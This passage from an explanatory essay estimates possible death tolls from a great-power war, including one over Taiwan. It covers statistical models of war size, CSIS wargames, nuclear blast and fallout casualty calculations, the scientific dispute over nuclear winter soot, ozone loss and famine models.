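where *H* is the world's population, 7.2 billion when they wrote, and *L* is the smallest toll they count. A war that killed 73 million people hardly moves on the new scale. A toll of 3.6 billion becomes about 5 billion, and as a toll approaches the whole population, its new value grows without limit. They fit a heavy-tailed curve to the stretched numbers and then convert the results back. From 565 conflicts over two thousand years, Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the true average toll is at least 1.5 times the average of the recorded ones, because the record is too short to contain the worst wars that could happen.

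They also adjust past death tolls for population growth. By their middle estimate, the Second World War killed about 3.2% of the people then alive, which would be about 250 million people today. Clauset doubts that wars grow in proportion to population, because doubling Canada's population should then make a war in Yemen more violent.

The bottom row of the table is the least reliable, since it extends the curve to a war sixty times larger than any in the data. For a war with a billion battle deaths, Clauset's *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) gave a median forecast of 1,339 years until such a war. According to Nautilus magazine, the range around that forecast ran from under 400 years to about 11,000. Even the 37% for a war like the Second World War depends heavily on the exponent. It drops to 23% if the exponent is one standard error higher and rises to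 55% if it is one standard error lower. In 2009 Clauset, Shalizi and Newman also found that a log-normal distribution, whose tail eventually thins out faster, was as plausible as a power law for the same wars.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller estimated in *Only the Dead* (2019) that any new war has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming twice as deadly as the Second World War. The formula above gives a similar figure, about 1 in 165. The two results are not independent, because both come from the Correlates of War data.

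These calculations also assume that the risk has not changed since the nineteenth century. Only five wars between 1940 and 2003 had more than 26,625 battle deaths, compared with 19 between 1823 and 1939. This drop could be luck, because Clauset found that most simulated histories with a constant risk contain a stretch at least as peaceful. The pattern would have to last about another century before researchers could rule that out.

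A war between the United States and China would also differ from most of these 95 wars. Most of them involved at least one state that could not have mobilised millions of soldiers, which suggests that a great-power war would tend to be larger. But few of them involved nuclear weapons on either side, and fear of these weapons might persuade both governments to stop early.

### A war over Taiwan

Wargames give more specific figures for the opening weeks. The best known is *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), by Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. They ran 24 games of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan set in 2026, and the invasion failed in most of them. About 3,200 Americans and 10,000 Chinese died in roughly three weeks of simulated fighting, and the United States usually lost two aircraft carriers.

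These losses are modest compared with those of the world wars because most of the fighting takes place at sea and in the air, and a ship may carry only a few hundred people. But the games left out nuclear weapons and civilian deaths, and they stopped after a few weeks even if neither government would have made peace. CSIS added nuclear weapons in *Confronting Armageddon* (2024), and some of its 15 games ended in a general nuclear exchange. Official games may offer little guidance on what happens once nuclear escalation begins. *The Real Impact of a Nuclear Bomb*, an opinion column in The Cipher Brief, relays a secondhand account that American military wargames usually end at that point because nobody is prepared to say where escalation would lead.

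Clauset's power law gives a rough idea of how deadly the war might become after its first weeks. Suppose 15,000 soldiers have died in those weeks, including Taiwanese and Japanese soldiers. If the final death toll follows the power law, the war has a 30% chance of reaching 150,000 battle deaths, a 9% chance of reaching 1.5 million and a 2.6% chance of reaching 15 million.

Clauset and colleagues compared battle deaths in each year of a war with those in the year before. In civil wars, deaths stayed the same in 44% of these comparisons, often because the data spread a total evenly over several years. In the rest, a tenfold or even hundredfold rise was about as likely as an equally large fall. Civil wars tended to shrink once they had become very large, but wars between states remained at risk of growing. If a war over Taiwan killed 15,000 soldiers in its first year and grew tenfold in each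 of the next two, it would kill almost 1.7 million in three years.

The evidence on wars between states is thin, with 97 yearly comparisons from 18 wars since 1946. About half of such wars end within two years, which leaves little time for repeated escalation. Still, Clauset and colleagues found that models without escalation could not produce wars as large as those in the historical record. A war's length is also a poor guide to its size, so a short war over Taiwan could still be large.

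Civilian deaths could outnumber all of these. *Estimating indirect mortality impacts of armed conflict in civilian populations* covers 193 countries from 1990 to 2017. Countries with an armed conflict had an average of 1,273 deaths a year per 100,000 people, compared with 962 in countries without one. Battle deaths equaled only 19 of the 311 extra deaths. War did not cause all the others, because poor countries have both more wars and higher death rates, but it clearly kills many people who are not counted as battle deaths.

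Taiwan has about 23 million people and imports nearly all its fuel. If a year of blockade and bombing raised the death rate there by one per thousand, about 23,000 more people would die, which is more than all the soldiers killed in a typical CSIS wargame. Missile attacks on cities, ports and power stations would add to that number.

### One nuclear explosion over a city

To calculate the direct deaths from a nuclear attack, researchers first assume the number of warheads, their explosive power, and where and at what height they explode. They then estimate how far the blast and heat reach and what share of the people at each distance would die, and multiply that share by the number of people who live there.

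An explosion in the lower atmosphere releases about half of its energy as blast, 35% as heat and 15% as radiation, according to the National Academies committee. Blast damage is easiest to calculate. The distance at which the blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield:

**d = d₁ × W^(1/3)**

Here *W* is the yield in kilotons and *d₁* is the distance for one kiloton. The committee gives a *d₁* of 280 metres for a pressure of 140 kilopascals above normal, enough to heavily damage buildings. For a 100-kiloton warhead, slightly more powerful than the most common American type, the distance is 1.3 kilometres.

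The height of a nuclear explosion affects how much it destroys, because the blast wave reflects off the ground and can combine with the wave still coming from above. At the best height, this spreads heavy damage over a wider area than an explosion on the ground would. For a 100-kiloton weapon, the height that spreads a blast pressure of 140 kilopascals over the widest area is about 850 metres. Local fallout stops being a serious problem above about 350 metres, so an attacker who wants to flatten as much of a city as possible would also produce little local fallout.

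The example below assumes a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, no warning and a 100-kiloton explosion high above the ground. The death rates are simplified from those in *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

| Distance from the centre | Area | Share who die | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.3 km | 5.3 km² | 100% | 53,000 |
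| 1.3 to 3.3 km | 28.9 km² | 50% | 145,000 |
| 3.3 to 5.5 km | 60.8 km² | 5% | 30,000 |

The total is about 228,000 deaths, which equals the number of people in 22.8 square kilometres. Multiplying this area, called the warhead's lethal area, by population density gives the number of deaths. The same warhead would kill about 23,000 people in a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre and 456,000 in a district with 20,000.

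For the 15-kiloton Hiroshima bomb, the lethal area falls to 6.4 square kilometres. The city centre had close to 10,000 people per square kilometre, so the method predicts about 64,000 deaths. The Cipher Brief gives about 70,000 killed, with thousands more dying later, so the method works reasonably well for the case that most resembles the example.

The agreement doesn't show that the method accounts for fire correctly. Fire alone destroyed 63% of Hiroshima's buildings, while blast alone destroyed 5%. If a firestorm killed everyone within 3.3 kilometres in the 100-kiloton example, the toll would rise from 228,000 to about 372,000. As yields increase, the range of heat also grows faster than that of blast, and a one-megaton explosion can burn skin about 19 kilometres away. The lethal areas below scale with blast, so they may be too small for the largest warheads. But buildings, hills and haze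 block heat, modern cities may burn less easily than Hiroshima did, and a few hours' warning would let some people leave.

### Deaths from fallout

A warhead that explodes on or near the ground kills fewer people by blast than one that explodes in the air, but its fallout can kill others far downwind. For a one-megaton weapon used on Detroit at night, OTA estimated 470,000 deaths from an explosion in the air and 220,000 from one on the ground. Neither figure included deaths from fallout.

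Fallout is most dangerous in the first days. Its radiation falls to about a tenth each time the hours since the explosion multiply by seven. Suppose the dose rate somewhere downwind is 3 sieverts an hour one hour after the explosion. (A sievert measures radiation by its effect on the body, and about 4 received quickly would kill half of the people exposed if they had no treatment.) After seven hours the rate is about 0.3, and after 49 hours it is about 0.03. Someone who stayed outdoors for those two days would receive

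5 × 3 × (1 − 49^−0.2) ≈ 8 sieverts

and would almost certainly die. Someone in a basement that blocked nine-tenths of the radiation would receive 0.8 sieverts and probably survive. If that person then came out and stayed in the area, they would receive nearly 3 more sieverts over the next four weeks. Survival would therefore depend on evacuation as well as shelter.

This sensitivity to shelter helps explain why estimates for attacks on missile silos vary so much. OTA estimated that a Soviet attack on American nuclear forces would kill between 1 million and 20 million people. Deaths could reach the upper end of that range even if no city centre were hit, because fallout could travel hundreds of kilometres from the silos. The toll would depend on the wind, the height of the explosions and how long people stayed indoors.

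### Why published tolls differ

The table shows some widely used estimates of direct deaths. Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security simulated a war between Russia and NATO in Plan A. Luisa Rodriguez estimated the toll of a US-Russia war in a 2019 essay for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Toon and colleagues studied wars between India and Pakistan in papers from 2007 and 2019. Xia and colleagues (2022) listed direct deaths alongside their better-known estimates of famine.

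| Estimate | Warheads | Main targets | Direct deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA (1979), attack on the United States | Thousands | Military and economic sites | 20 to 160 million |
| Toon and colleagues (2007) | 100 of 15 kilotons | Indian and Pakistani cities | About 20 million |
| Toon and colleagues (2019) | 250 of 15 to 100 kilotons | Indian and Pakistani cities | 50 to 125 million |
| Plan A (2019) | Many hundreds | Nuclear forces, then cities | 34 million |
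| Rodriguez (2019) | US and Russian arsenals | Forces and cities | 51 million (30 to 75 million) |
| Xia and colleagues (2022), smallest war | 100 of 15 kilotons | Indian and Pakistani cities | 27 million |
| Xia and colleagues (2022), largest war | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | Cities in a US-Russia war | 360 million |

The choice of targets explains much of the spread. In Plan A, strikes on military forces kill or injure about 6 million people. Each side then aims five to ten warheads at each of the other's 30 largest cities and economic centres, killing or injuring another 85 million within 45 minutes.

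Population density explains why a war in South Asia could kill more people than a much larger war between Russia and NATO. Xia and colleagues estimate that 250 warheads of 100 kilotons on Indian and Pakistani cities would kill 127 million people, or about 508,000 per warhead. In the example above, a warhead of that size would kill that many people only where the density exceeded 22,000 people per square kilometre. Some South Asian districts are that crowded, but few places in the United States or Russia are.

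Each additional warhead also kills fewer people, because the first ones hit the most crowded places. Xia and colleagues estimate that doubling the number of 100-kiloton warheads used in South Asia from 250 to 500 raises the toll by only 29%, to 164 million. In their largest war, which uses 4,400 warheads, each one kills about 82,000 people on average, so multiplying the toll for 100 warheads by 44 would greatly overstate the total.

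The estimates also differ in which deaths they count. Plan A's 34 million covers people killed in the first hours and excludes deaths from fallout. Plan A also estimates that another 57 million would be injured. If a third of them died because hospitals were destroyed or overwhelmed, the toll would reach 53 million, close to Rodriguez's figure. OTA's range is so wide partly because the upper end assumes little protection from fallout and the lower end assumes that many people have left the cities.

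All of these numbers may be too low. A review published by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that researchers had tended to underestimate the physical consequences of nuclear war, and that nobody could yet assess all the effects together. Models generally include the effects that are easiest to calculate, such as blast, and omit some harder ones, such as the loss of water and power.

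### Four scenarios for the number of warheads

The National Academies committee specified yields and locations for its four scenarios but assigned no probabilities to the scenarios. It counted a target as urban if it was in or next to a population centre of more than 100,000 people.

| Scenario | Warheads | Urban targets | Yields on urban targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large exchange | 2,000 | 400 | 120 of 500 kilotons, 280 of 100 |
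| Moderate exchange | 400 | 180 | 20 of 1,000 kilotons, 120 of 500, 40 of 100 |
| Regional war | 150 | 20 | 20 of 20 kilotons |
| Single use | 1 | 0 | None |

The large exchange represents a war between the United States and Russia that begins with about 500 shorter-range weapons and grows to include 1,500 long-range ones. The moderate exchange represents a war between the United States and China in which each side fires roughly half as many weapons as the committee thought China had. The committee assumed half because enemy attacks would destroy some weapons, others would fail or be stopped by defences, and governments would keep some in reserve.

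Lethal area gives a rough comparison of the scenarios. It is about 8 square kilometres for a 20-kiloton warhead, 67 for 500 kilotons and 106 for one megaton, if each explodes at a good height for blast. The warheads aimed at cities then have a combined lethal area of about 14,400 square kilometres in the large exchange and about 11,000 in the moderate one. The large exchange has five times as many warheads but only 30% more lethal area over cities, because the moderate exchange uses more powerful warheads there and aims a larger share of its warheads at cities.

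The regional scenario is much less deadly than the wars Toon and colleagues modelled. Assuming population densities of 20,000 people per square kilometre in the cities and 400 elsewhere, its 150 warheads would kill about 3.5 million people. Toon and colleagues' 100 smaller warheads would kill about 20 million, because all of them hit crowded urban areas, while 130 of the committee's 150 fall outside cities.

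In the single-use scenario, the attacker explodes one 20-kiloton warhead outside a city to show that it is willing to go further. The explosion would kill nobody over empty sea, about 800 people over farmland with 100 people per square kilometre, and about 23,000 over an air base beside a town with 3,000 people per square kilometre. Any of these would be unprecedented between nuclear powers, but the direct toll could be smaller than that of three weeks of conventional fighting.

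### A rough toll for the United States and China

*Chinese Nuclear Forces and U.S. Nuclear War Planning* (2006), by the Federation of American Scientists and the Natural Resources Defense Council, modelled an American nuclear attack on Chinese missile silos and a Chinese nuclear attack on 20 American cities. In the model, each attack caused millions of casualties. China then had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States, so the results are of little use for estimating the toll of a war with the present arsenals.

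The committee's moderate scenario allows a newer, illustrative estimate. If half of the 180 urban warheads hit each country, with the same mix of yields, the combined lethal area in each is about 5,500 square kilometres. The population densities below are assumed, with Chinese cities more than three times as dense as American ones.

| Where the urban warheads land | People per km² (China / United States) | Deaths if all explode high in the air | Deaths at the scenario's heights, before fallout |
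|---|---|---|---|
| Outskirts and nearby bases | 2,500 / 750 | 18 million | 10 million |
| Average built-up areas | 5,000 / 1,500 | 36 million | 20 million |
| City centres | 10,000 / 3,000 | 72 million | 40 million |

The last column is lower because the committee assumes that 150 of the 180 urban warheads explode on or near the ground, where blast kills about 47% as many people as in an air burst, judging by OTA's figures for Detroit. This assumption is surprising because attackers usually need low explosions to destroy hardened silos, not cities. Low explosions would also produce intense fallout in and around the cities, and the resulting deaths could offset much or all of the difference between the two columns.

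The other 220 warheads add only about a million blast deaths if they fall on areas with 100 people per square kilometre. In every row, about three-quarters of the urban deaths are in China.

The true toll could fall outside even this wide range of 10 to 70 million. The assumed yields matter most on the American side, because the most common American warhead yields only 90 kilotons. If all 90 warheads aimed at Chinese cities yielded 100 kilotons and exploded high in the air, deaths there in the middle row would fall from 28 million to 10 million. The calculation also assumes that lethal areas never overlap, which overstates the toll if several warheads hit the same city. Firestorms and untreated injuries would raise the toll.

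The United States might also fire many more than 200 warheads. The Natural Resources Defense Council estimated that the American target list included 300 to 400 sites in China (NRDC 2001). China has since built more than 300 new missile silos, most of them in thinly populated northern and western regions. If the United States used the additional warheads against those silos, most of the extra deaths would probably come from fallout. If it used them against cities instead, the death toll would rise proportionally less than the number of warheads, because the first 90 would already have hit many of the most crowded places.

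## From burning cities to a colder climate

The largest estimates of famine after a nuclear war depend on smoke from burning cities. Warheads of today's sizes also raise dust, but the National Academies committee expects the dust to be minor compared with the smoke. Soot, the black carbon particles in the smoke that absorb sunlight, is usually measured in teragrams (1 Tg is a million tonnes).

The committee uses a formula that two atmospheric chemists devised in 1980 for forest and grass fires. With one more factor for height, it becomes:

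**S = A × F × b × e × h**

*S* is the mass of soot that reaches the stratosphere, *A* is the area that burns, and *F* is the mass of fuel per square metre of that area. *b* is the share of the fuel that burns, *e* is the mass of soot from each kilogram of burned fuel, and *h* is the share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere. Halving any one of these five factors halves *S*.

### Fuel and firestorms

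Fuel load is the mass of everything that can burn per square metre of ground, expressed as an equivalent mass of wood. Open space lowers it a great deal. In a 1991 inventory of American cities, homes and their contents held 134 kilograms per square metre of the ground they stood on. But homes covered only 9.7% of residential land, so residential districts averaged 13 kilograms per square metre. Commercial districts averaged 24 and industrial districts 44.

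The fuel load also affects what kind of fire develops. In a firestorm, separate fires merge under one column of rising hot air, which draws in wind from all sides, holds the fire in place and burns nearly everything. In a conflagration, wind drives a front of flame across the city. A 1965 study set four conditions for a firestorm:

- at least 39 kilograms of fuel per square metre
- half of the buildings on fire at once
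- wind below 3.6 metres per second
- a burning area of more than 1.3 square kilometres

American cities average 14 to 21 kilograms, well below the first condition's threshold of 39. Some experts doubted as early as 1979 that American or Soviet cities held enough fuel, according to Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*. But the threshold is the estimate for Hiroshima, where a firestorm did occur, so nobody knows whether 30 would have been enough.

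In a US-China war, the fires would depend heavily on how much fuel Chinese cities contain. Surveys measure fuel per square metre of floor, not ground, and found about 25 kilograms in homes in the Yangtze delta. If ten-storey blocks with that much fuel on every floor covered a fifth of a district, the district would hold 10 × 25 × 0.2 = 50 kilograms per square metre of ground, enough for a firestorm by the 1965 rule. Two-storey houses covering the same share of land would give only 10. Concrete towers might also collapse and bury their contents before the contents could burn.

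Toon and colleagues, whose estimates of direct deaths in South Asia appear above, calculated the fuel in a city from its population, assuming 11 tonnes per person. At that rate, a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre has 110 kilograms of fuel per square metre. A later study of Washington, D.C., found that fuel per person varied twelvefold with the type of land use, from 3.2 to 37.9 tonnes.

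The blast of a nuclear explosion starts fires but can also hinder them, because rubble may reduce the initial burning by 30% to 40% in some cases. The fire at Nagasaki covered about a quarter of the area of the one at Hiroshima, although the bomb was more powerful. Hills probably shielded part of the city from the heat, and there was less to burn. Climate studies have usually assumed that every warhead starts a mass fire, which the committee considers unlikely.

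### How much soot a fire makes

The soot from a kilogram of fuel depends on the material and on how much air reaches the flames. The National Academies committee compares these values:

| What burns | Soot per kilogram of fuel |
|---|---|
| Forests | 0.5 g |
| Garbage | 1.4 g |
| Buildings | 7.7 g |
| Oil at sea after the Deepwater Horizon spill | 39 to 53 g |
| Cities after a nuclear attack, as Toon and colleagues assume | 20 g |

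Toon and colleagues' value is 2.6 times the one for buildings. It could be right for a district with large stores of oil and plastic, but nobody has measured the soot from a burning modern city. In the 1980s, SCOPE's *Sources and Properties of Smoke and Dust*, part of an international scientific assessment, warned that the data came mainly from small laboratory fires that might not represent mass fires. The evidence on urban fuels still comes mostly from experimental fires, many in enclosed spaces.

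### How high the smoke rises

Rain or settling usually removes smoke from the troposphere, the lower atmosphere where weather occurs, within a few days to a few weeks. The stratosphere begins at about 7 kilometres near the poles and up to 20 near the equator. Smoke from the 1943 Hamburg firestorm reached an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres, close to the bottom of the stratosphere at that latitude.

Moisture strongly affects how much soot reaches the stratosphere. As a plume rises and cools, its water vapour condenses and releases heat, which can lift the smoke several kilometres higher. Tarshish and Romps concluded in 2022 that firestorm plumes need this heat to reach the stratosphere. Condensation can also produce rain that washes soot out of the plume. Fresh soot repels water, but it gradually acquires coatings that make it easier for rain to remove. According to the National Academies committee,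 no experimental data exist on how much soot from nuclear fires rain would remove.

Smoke can reach the stratosphere gradually, because soot in the upper troposphere absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises further. After the Australian wildfires of 2019–2020, satellites observed smoke climbing from 14 to 30 kilometres in under three months. A model reproduced the rise with smoke that was only about 2.5% soot and otherwise other organic material. Some models of nuclear war assume pure soot, which rises faster and higher and therefore stays aloft longer.

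The Australian fires also give a rough estimate of *h*. They produced about 7.5 Tg of smoke particles, of which about 1.1 Tg, or 15%, reached the stratosphere. The committee's estimate is 28%, plus or minus 27 percentage points. It is higher because the committee averaged the ratio over many random combinations of the two uncertain figures, and the combinations with little smoke at the surface pull the average up. Not all of the Australian fires created storm clouds that could lift smoke so high, so intense city fires might send up a larger share.

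### Three hundred burning cities

Suppose 300 warheads of 100 kilotons each set fire to a different urban area. The Hiroshima firestorm covered 11.65 square kilometres. If the burned area grew in proportion to yield, a 100-kiloton warhead would burn 78 square kilometres. If it grew only as fast as the area of blast damage, the warhead would burn 41 square kilometres. The two right-hand columns below use 50 square kilometres per warhead. The left-hand column uses assumptions close to those of Toon and colleagues for a very dense city.

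| | Dense cities, all firestorms | Moderate fuel | Little fuel, less soot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area burned per warhead | 78 km² | 50 km² | 50 km² |
| Fuel per square metre | 110 kg | 40 kg | 10 kg |
| Share of fuel that burns | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Soot per kilogram burned | 20 g | 20 g | 7.7 g |
| Share reaching the stratosphere | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Soot in the stratosphere | 41 Tg | 3 Tg | 0.3 Tg |

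For the middle column, the calculation is:

300 × 50 km² × 40 kg/m² × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 3 Tg

The middle and right-hand columns differ in only two factors. One column assumes a quarter as much fuel as the other and about two-fifths as much soot per kilogram, which makes its result ten times smaller. All the values for these two factors come from published work, and none is the most extreme available.

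The real difference would probably be larger because the factors are not independent. A district with 10 kilograms per square metre is unlikely to have a firestorm, so its weaker fires would also lift a smaller share of their soot. If that share were 5% instead of 50%, the right-hand result would fall to 0.03 Tg, less than a thousandth of the left-hand one.

The committee's scenario for a US-China war has 180 warheads aimed at urban targets, most of them more powerful than 100 kilotons. If the burned area scales with the area of blast damage, the fires would cover about 20,000 square kilometres, a third more than in the two right-hand columns. The same assumptions give between 0.4 and 4 teragrams. This estimate doesn't account for overlapping fires or for the scenario's many low-altitude explosions, which would ignite less. If dense cities burned completely, the figure could rise to tens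 of teragrams.

### Los Alamos against the nuclear winter studies

The best-known dispute concerns a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons over the other's cities. In 2007 Toon, Robock and colleagues estimated that the fires would put about 5 Tg of soot into the upper atmosphere. In their climate model, the soot cooled the world by 1.25°C on average, and the world was still half a degree cooler after ten years.

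In 2018 Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the fires themselves. These fires produced up to 3.69 Tg of soot, but the vast majority never rose above about 12 kilometres, and rain soon removed it. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. When they placed 5 Tg directly in the upper troposphere, their climate model gave results similar to the earlier ones, so the two groups disagree much more about the fires than about how the climate responds to soot.

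The Los Alamos simulation also used an extreme value, which raised its soot estimate. Reisner and colleagues assumed that all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot, which the National Academies committee treats as a worst case. With the value for burning buildings, the total would have been less than 0.03 Tg. The effect on climate also depends on how high the soot rises. The world's wildfires emit roughly 2 to 4 Tg of soot a year, but most of it stays low in the atmosphere.

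In a 2019 comment, Robock, Toon and a co-author criticised the simulation by Reisner and colleagues. They objected that its target held far less fuel than an Indian or Pakistani city centre, that it left out the heat from condensing water, and that it covered only about 40 minutes of the fire. The Hamburg fire took two to three hours to reach its greatest intensity. Reisner and colleagues replied the same year and stood by their conclusion. They had assumed only about 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre because, they argued, South Asian cities consist largely of concrete.

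Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons-design laboratory, simulated a range of fires in 2020. With about 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the smoke rose only a few kilometres, rain removed it quickly, and it had no global effect on the climate. More intense fires put more smoke into the upper troposphere and had larger effects. The results suggest that either side could be right about some cities, depending on the fuel.

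Surveys of Indian buildings do not fully support either assumption. Homes in Kanpur, a large northern city, held about 30 kilograms of fuel per square metre of floor. If four-storey buildings with that much fuel on each floor covered 30% of a district, it would have 36 kilograms per square metre of ground. That is more than three times the Los Alamos figure but only about a quarter of the 160 that Wagman and colleagues used for their most fuel-rich fires. It is also just below the supposed threshold for a firestorm, so small errors in the estimates for such a district could change the type of fire and therefore the whole result.

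### Less light, colder land, less rain

There is less uncertainty about the effects of the soot once it is aloft, but still a considerable amount. Models give similar results for up to about 5 Tg in the stratosphere, with each teragram reducing the sunlight at the ground by a global average of about 2.7 watts per square metre, from a normal level of about 185. The 3 Tg in the example would therefore block about 4% of sunlight, and the 0.3 Tg about 0.4%.

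Larger amounts of soot have less effect per teragram because the first soot absorbs much of the light. Toon and colleagues' 2019 study of a war between India and Pakistan found that 16 to 36 Tg would reduce sunlight by 20% to 35%. If every teragram blocked 2.7 watts per square meter, 36 Tg would block more than half.

Models differ more on how long the soot lasts. In the model that Wagman and colleagues used, 5 Tg of soot falls to 37% of that amount in two to three years. In a model used in several of the more pessimistic studies, this takes about eight years. After five years, about 14% of the soot would remain if the decline to 37% takes two and a half years, and 54% if it takes eight. The total sunlight lost before the soot clears would be about three times as large in the slower case.

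Land cools within weeks and the ocean much more slowly. A colder surface evaporates less water, so rainfall declines. In the 2019 study, the loss of sunlight cooled the world by 2 to 5°C and reduced rainfall by 15% to 30%, and recovery took more than ten years. The ocean can also keep the climate cool after the soot has gone. The interiors of continents, where much of the world's grain grows, cool more than the coasts and more than the global average.

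Coupe and colleagues (2019) studied the largest case, 150 Tg of soot from a war between the United States and Russia. In both climate models they used, summer temperatures fell below freezing across much of the Northern Hemisphere. Robock and colleagues (2007) had found that this much soot would cool the world by 7 to 8°C, more than the difference between today and the last ice age, and reduce rainfall by about 45%.

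Both models began with 150 Tg of soot, so their agreement is good evidence about what that amount would do, but not that a war would produce it. The 1983 study that made nuclear winter famous assumed a war of about 5,000 megatons and estimated 70 Tg of soot, with only about 3.5 Tg of the soot from city fires reaching the stratosphere. Xia and colleagues connect the 150 Tg with 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons, less than a tenth of that explosive power. Their figure is so much higher largely because, in their scenario, every warhead strikes a city and most of the soot reaches the stratosphere. The National Academies' large-exchange scenario has only 400 urban targets.

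### The National Academies' verdict

The US Congress asked for a new assessment in its defence act for 2021, and the National Academies published it in June 2025. The committee ran no models of its own and neither confirmed nor rejected nuclear winter. It judged that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about how a war would unfold, how cities burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond.

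The National Academies committee stresses uncertainty, and the formula gives a rough idea of how fast it builds up. If each of the five factors could be twice or half its estimated value and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically uncertain by a factor of about 4.7 in either direction (2 to the power √5). If the errors all go the same way, the product is off by a factor of 32. Fuel, the share that burns and the height of the smoke tend to rise and fall together, so 4.7 is probably too low.

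The committee assumed that a state would use about half of its arsenal, as the National Academies had in their 1975 and 1985 studies. If planners halved the number of warheads used by giving up attacks on remote silos, the soot would hardly change, but it could fall by far more than half if they spared cities instead.

The report drew criticism from people who take the danger more seriously. Schiff, in *Nuclear Winter Update*, objects that it would have the American nuclear weapons establishment model the smoke using secret assumptions about targets, so other scientists could not check the work. He also complains that the report never recognises that a nuclear war could cause a climate catastrophe. That is overstated, because the report's summary mentions possible "long-lasting ice age conditions", though without giving a probability.

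The committee mainly recommends that several groups run the same cases in different models and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming. In December 2024, the United Nations General Assembly voted to create a separate panel of 21 experts, which is due to report at the end of 2027. According to Schiff, China voted for the study, the United States abstained, and Russia, France and Britain voted against it. Neither effort can remove the uncertainty about targets, since governments keep their war plans secret and might not follow them.

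### Ozone and skin cancer

Soot would also damage the ozone layer, which blocks most of the ultraviolet light that burns skin. The soot would heat the stratosphere, by as much as 80°C at some heights in one set of simulations, and this would speed up the reactions that destroy ozone. Nitrogen oxides from the fireballs would destroy more ozone. Chlorine from burning cities could add to the loss through reactions on the surface of smoke particles, a process that older models left out.

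Estimates of ozone loss depend on the chemistry in the model. A 2021 study found that 5 Tg of soot would destroy about 25% of the world's ozone, and that recovery would take about 12 years. A 2025 study that added chlorine and bromine from urban fuels put the loss at about 40% for the same amount of soot. For 150 Tg, the 2021 study found a peak loss of about 75%.

In the preprint *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) estimated how these losses would affect skin cancer deaths worldwide. They combined local ultraviolet levels from the two earlier studies with national death rates and an estimate of how well local skin colour protects people.

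| War | First 10 to 15 years | Over a century |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 5 Tg | 5,300 to 9,800 more deaths | 21,200 to 75,000 more |
| United States and Russia, 150 Tg | 8,500 fewer deaths | 15,800 fewer |

The larger war reduces skin cancer because its soot also blocks ultraviolet light. The most harmful ultraviolet falls by about 90% within six months. It rises above normal only after about six years, as the soot clears while the ozone is still thin, and reaches about 40% above normal by the eighth or ninth year.

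Xu and colleagues estimate 75,000 extra deaths from the smaller war over a century, or 750 a year, which is about 1% more than the normal toll of roughly 72,000 a year. They call the extra deaths comparable to the normal toll, but this compares a century's total with a single year's. The extra deaths are also less than 0.3% of the 27 million that Xia and colleagues expect from the explosions in the same war.

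The estimates leave out deaths from fighting and hunger, and assume that people spend as much time outdoors as before. In the larger war, many of the people who avoid skin cancer in the model would already have starved, since the most cited estimate of famine deaths in that war exceeds 5 billion. Skin cancer has too small an effect to matter for the total death toll. Ozone loss could matter more through its effects on crops, livestock and fish, which Xu and colleagues did not estimate.

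## Famine deaths after a nuclear war

The estimate of more than 5 billion famine deaths comes from *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* by Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022). They assumed six amounts of soot in the stratosphere, from 5 to 150 Tg, and calculated how much food each country would have in the second year after the war. Because they assumed the amounts of soot, all the doubts about how well cities burn also apply to their death tolls.

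### From soot to calories

The calculation starts with a climate model, in which the soot enters the stratosphere in mid-May. Average cooling over farmland peaks at 1.5°C with 5 Tg of soot and at 14.8°C with 150 Tg. A crop model then uses the temperature, rainfall and sunlight to calculate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and the growth of grass. A fishery model calculates the catch at sea from the water temperature and the growth of plankton. Fish stocks decline less than crops, but the world's catch is far too small to replace the lost grain.

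These crops and fish supply almost half of the calories that people eat. For all other crops, Xia and colleagues assumed the average percentage loss of the four they simulated. In their model, meat, milk and eggs decline in line with grass and feed, and farmers keep planting the same crops in the same places.

The result also depends heavily on the assumptions that people eat all the stored food in the first year and that all international food trade stops. If a country normally grows 40% of the wheat it uses, the loss of trade cuts its wheat supply to 40% of its usual level before the weather has any effect.

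### From calories to deaths

The last step converts a food shortage into deaths. Each country gives as many people as possible just enough food to live and work, a world average of 1,911 kilocalories a day, and gives everyone else nothing. In symbols:

**deaths = N × (1 − C / R)**

*N* is the population, *C* the calories available per person and *R* the calories required per person. If *C* is at least as large as *R*, nobody starves.

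For example, 37 Tg of soot would cut the American food supply by 75.7%, leaving 24.3%. The published figures imply that in 2010, the year of the food data, the supply was about 1.66 times the requirement. The number of deaths is then:

312 million × (1 − 0.243 × 1.66) ≈ 186 million

By this formula, Americans could lose 40% of their food before anyone starved. China's supply was only about 1.11 times its requirement, so deaths there would begin after a loss of about 10%.

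No country would divide its food in this way. If a country had 90% of the food it needs, the formula would give a death toll of 10%, but if people shared the food equally, each would get about 1,720 kilocalories a day, and most would lose weight but survive for a long time. If the country had only half of what it needs, equal shares of about 960 kilocalories a day would slowly starve almost everyone, and far more than half could die before the survivors had enough. The formula therefore probably overestimates deaths in small shortages and may underestimate them in very large ones.

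Strictly speaking, the formula counts people the food supply cannot support. In 2026, Xu and colleagues cited the results more cautiously, as 0.26 to 5.3 billion people who could lack sufficient food rather than as deaths.

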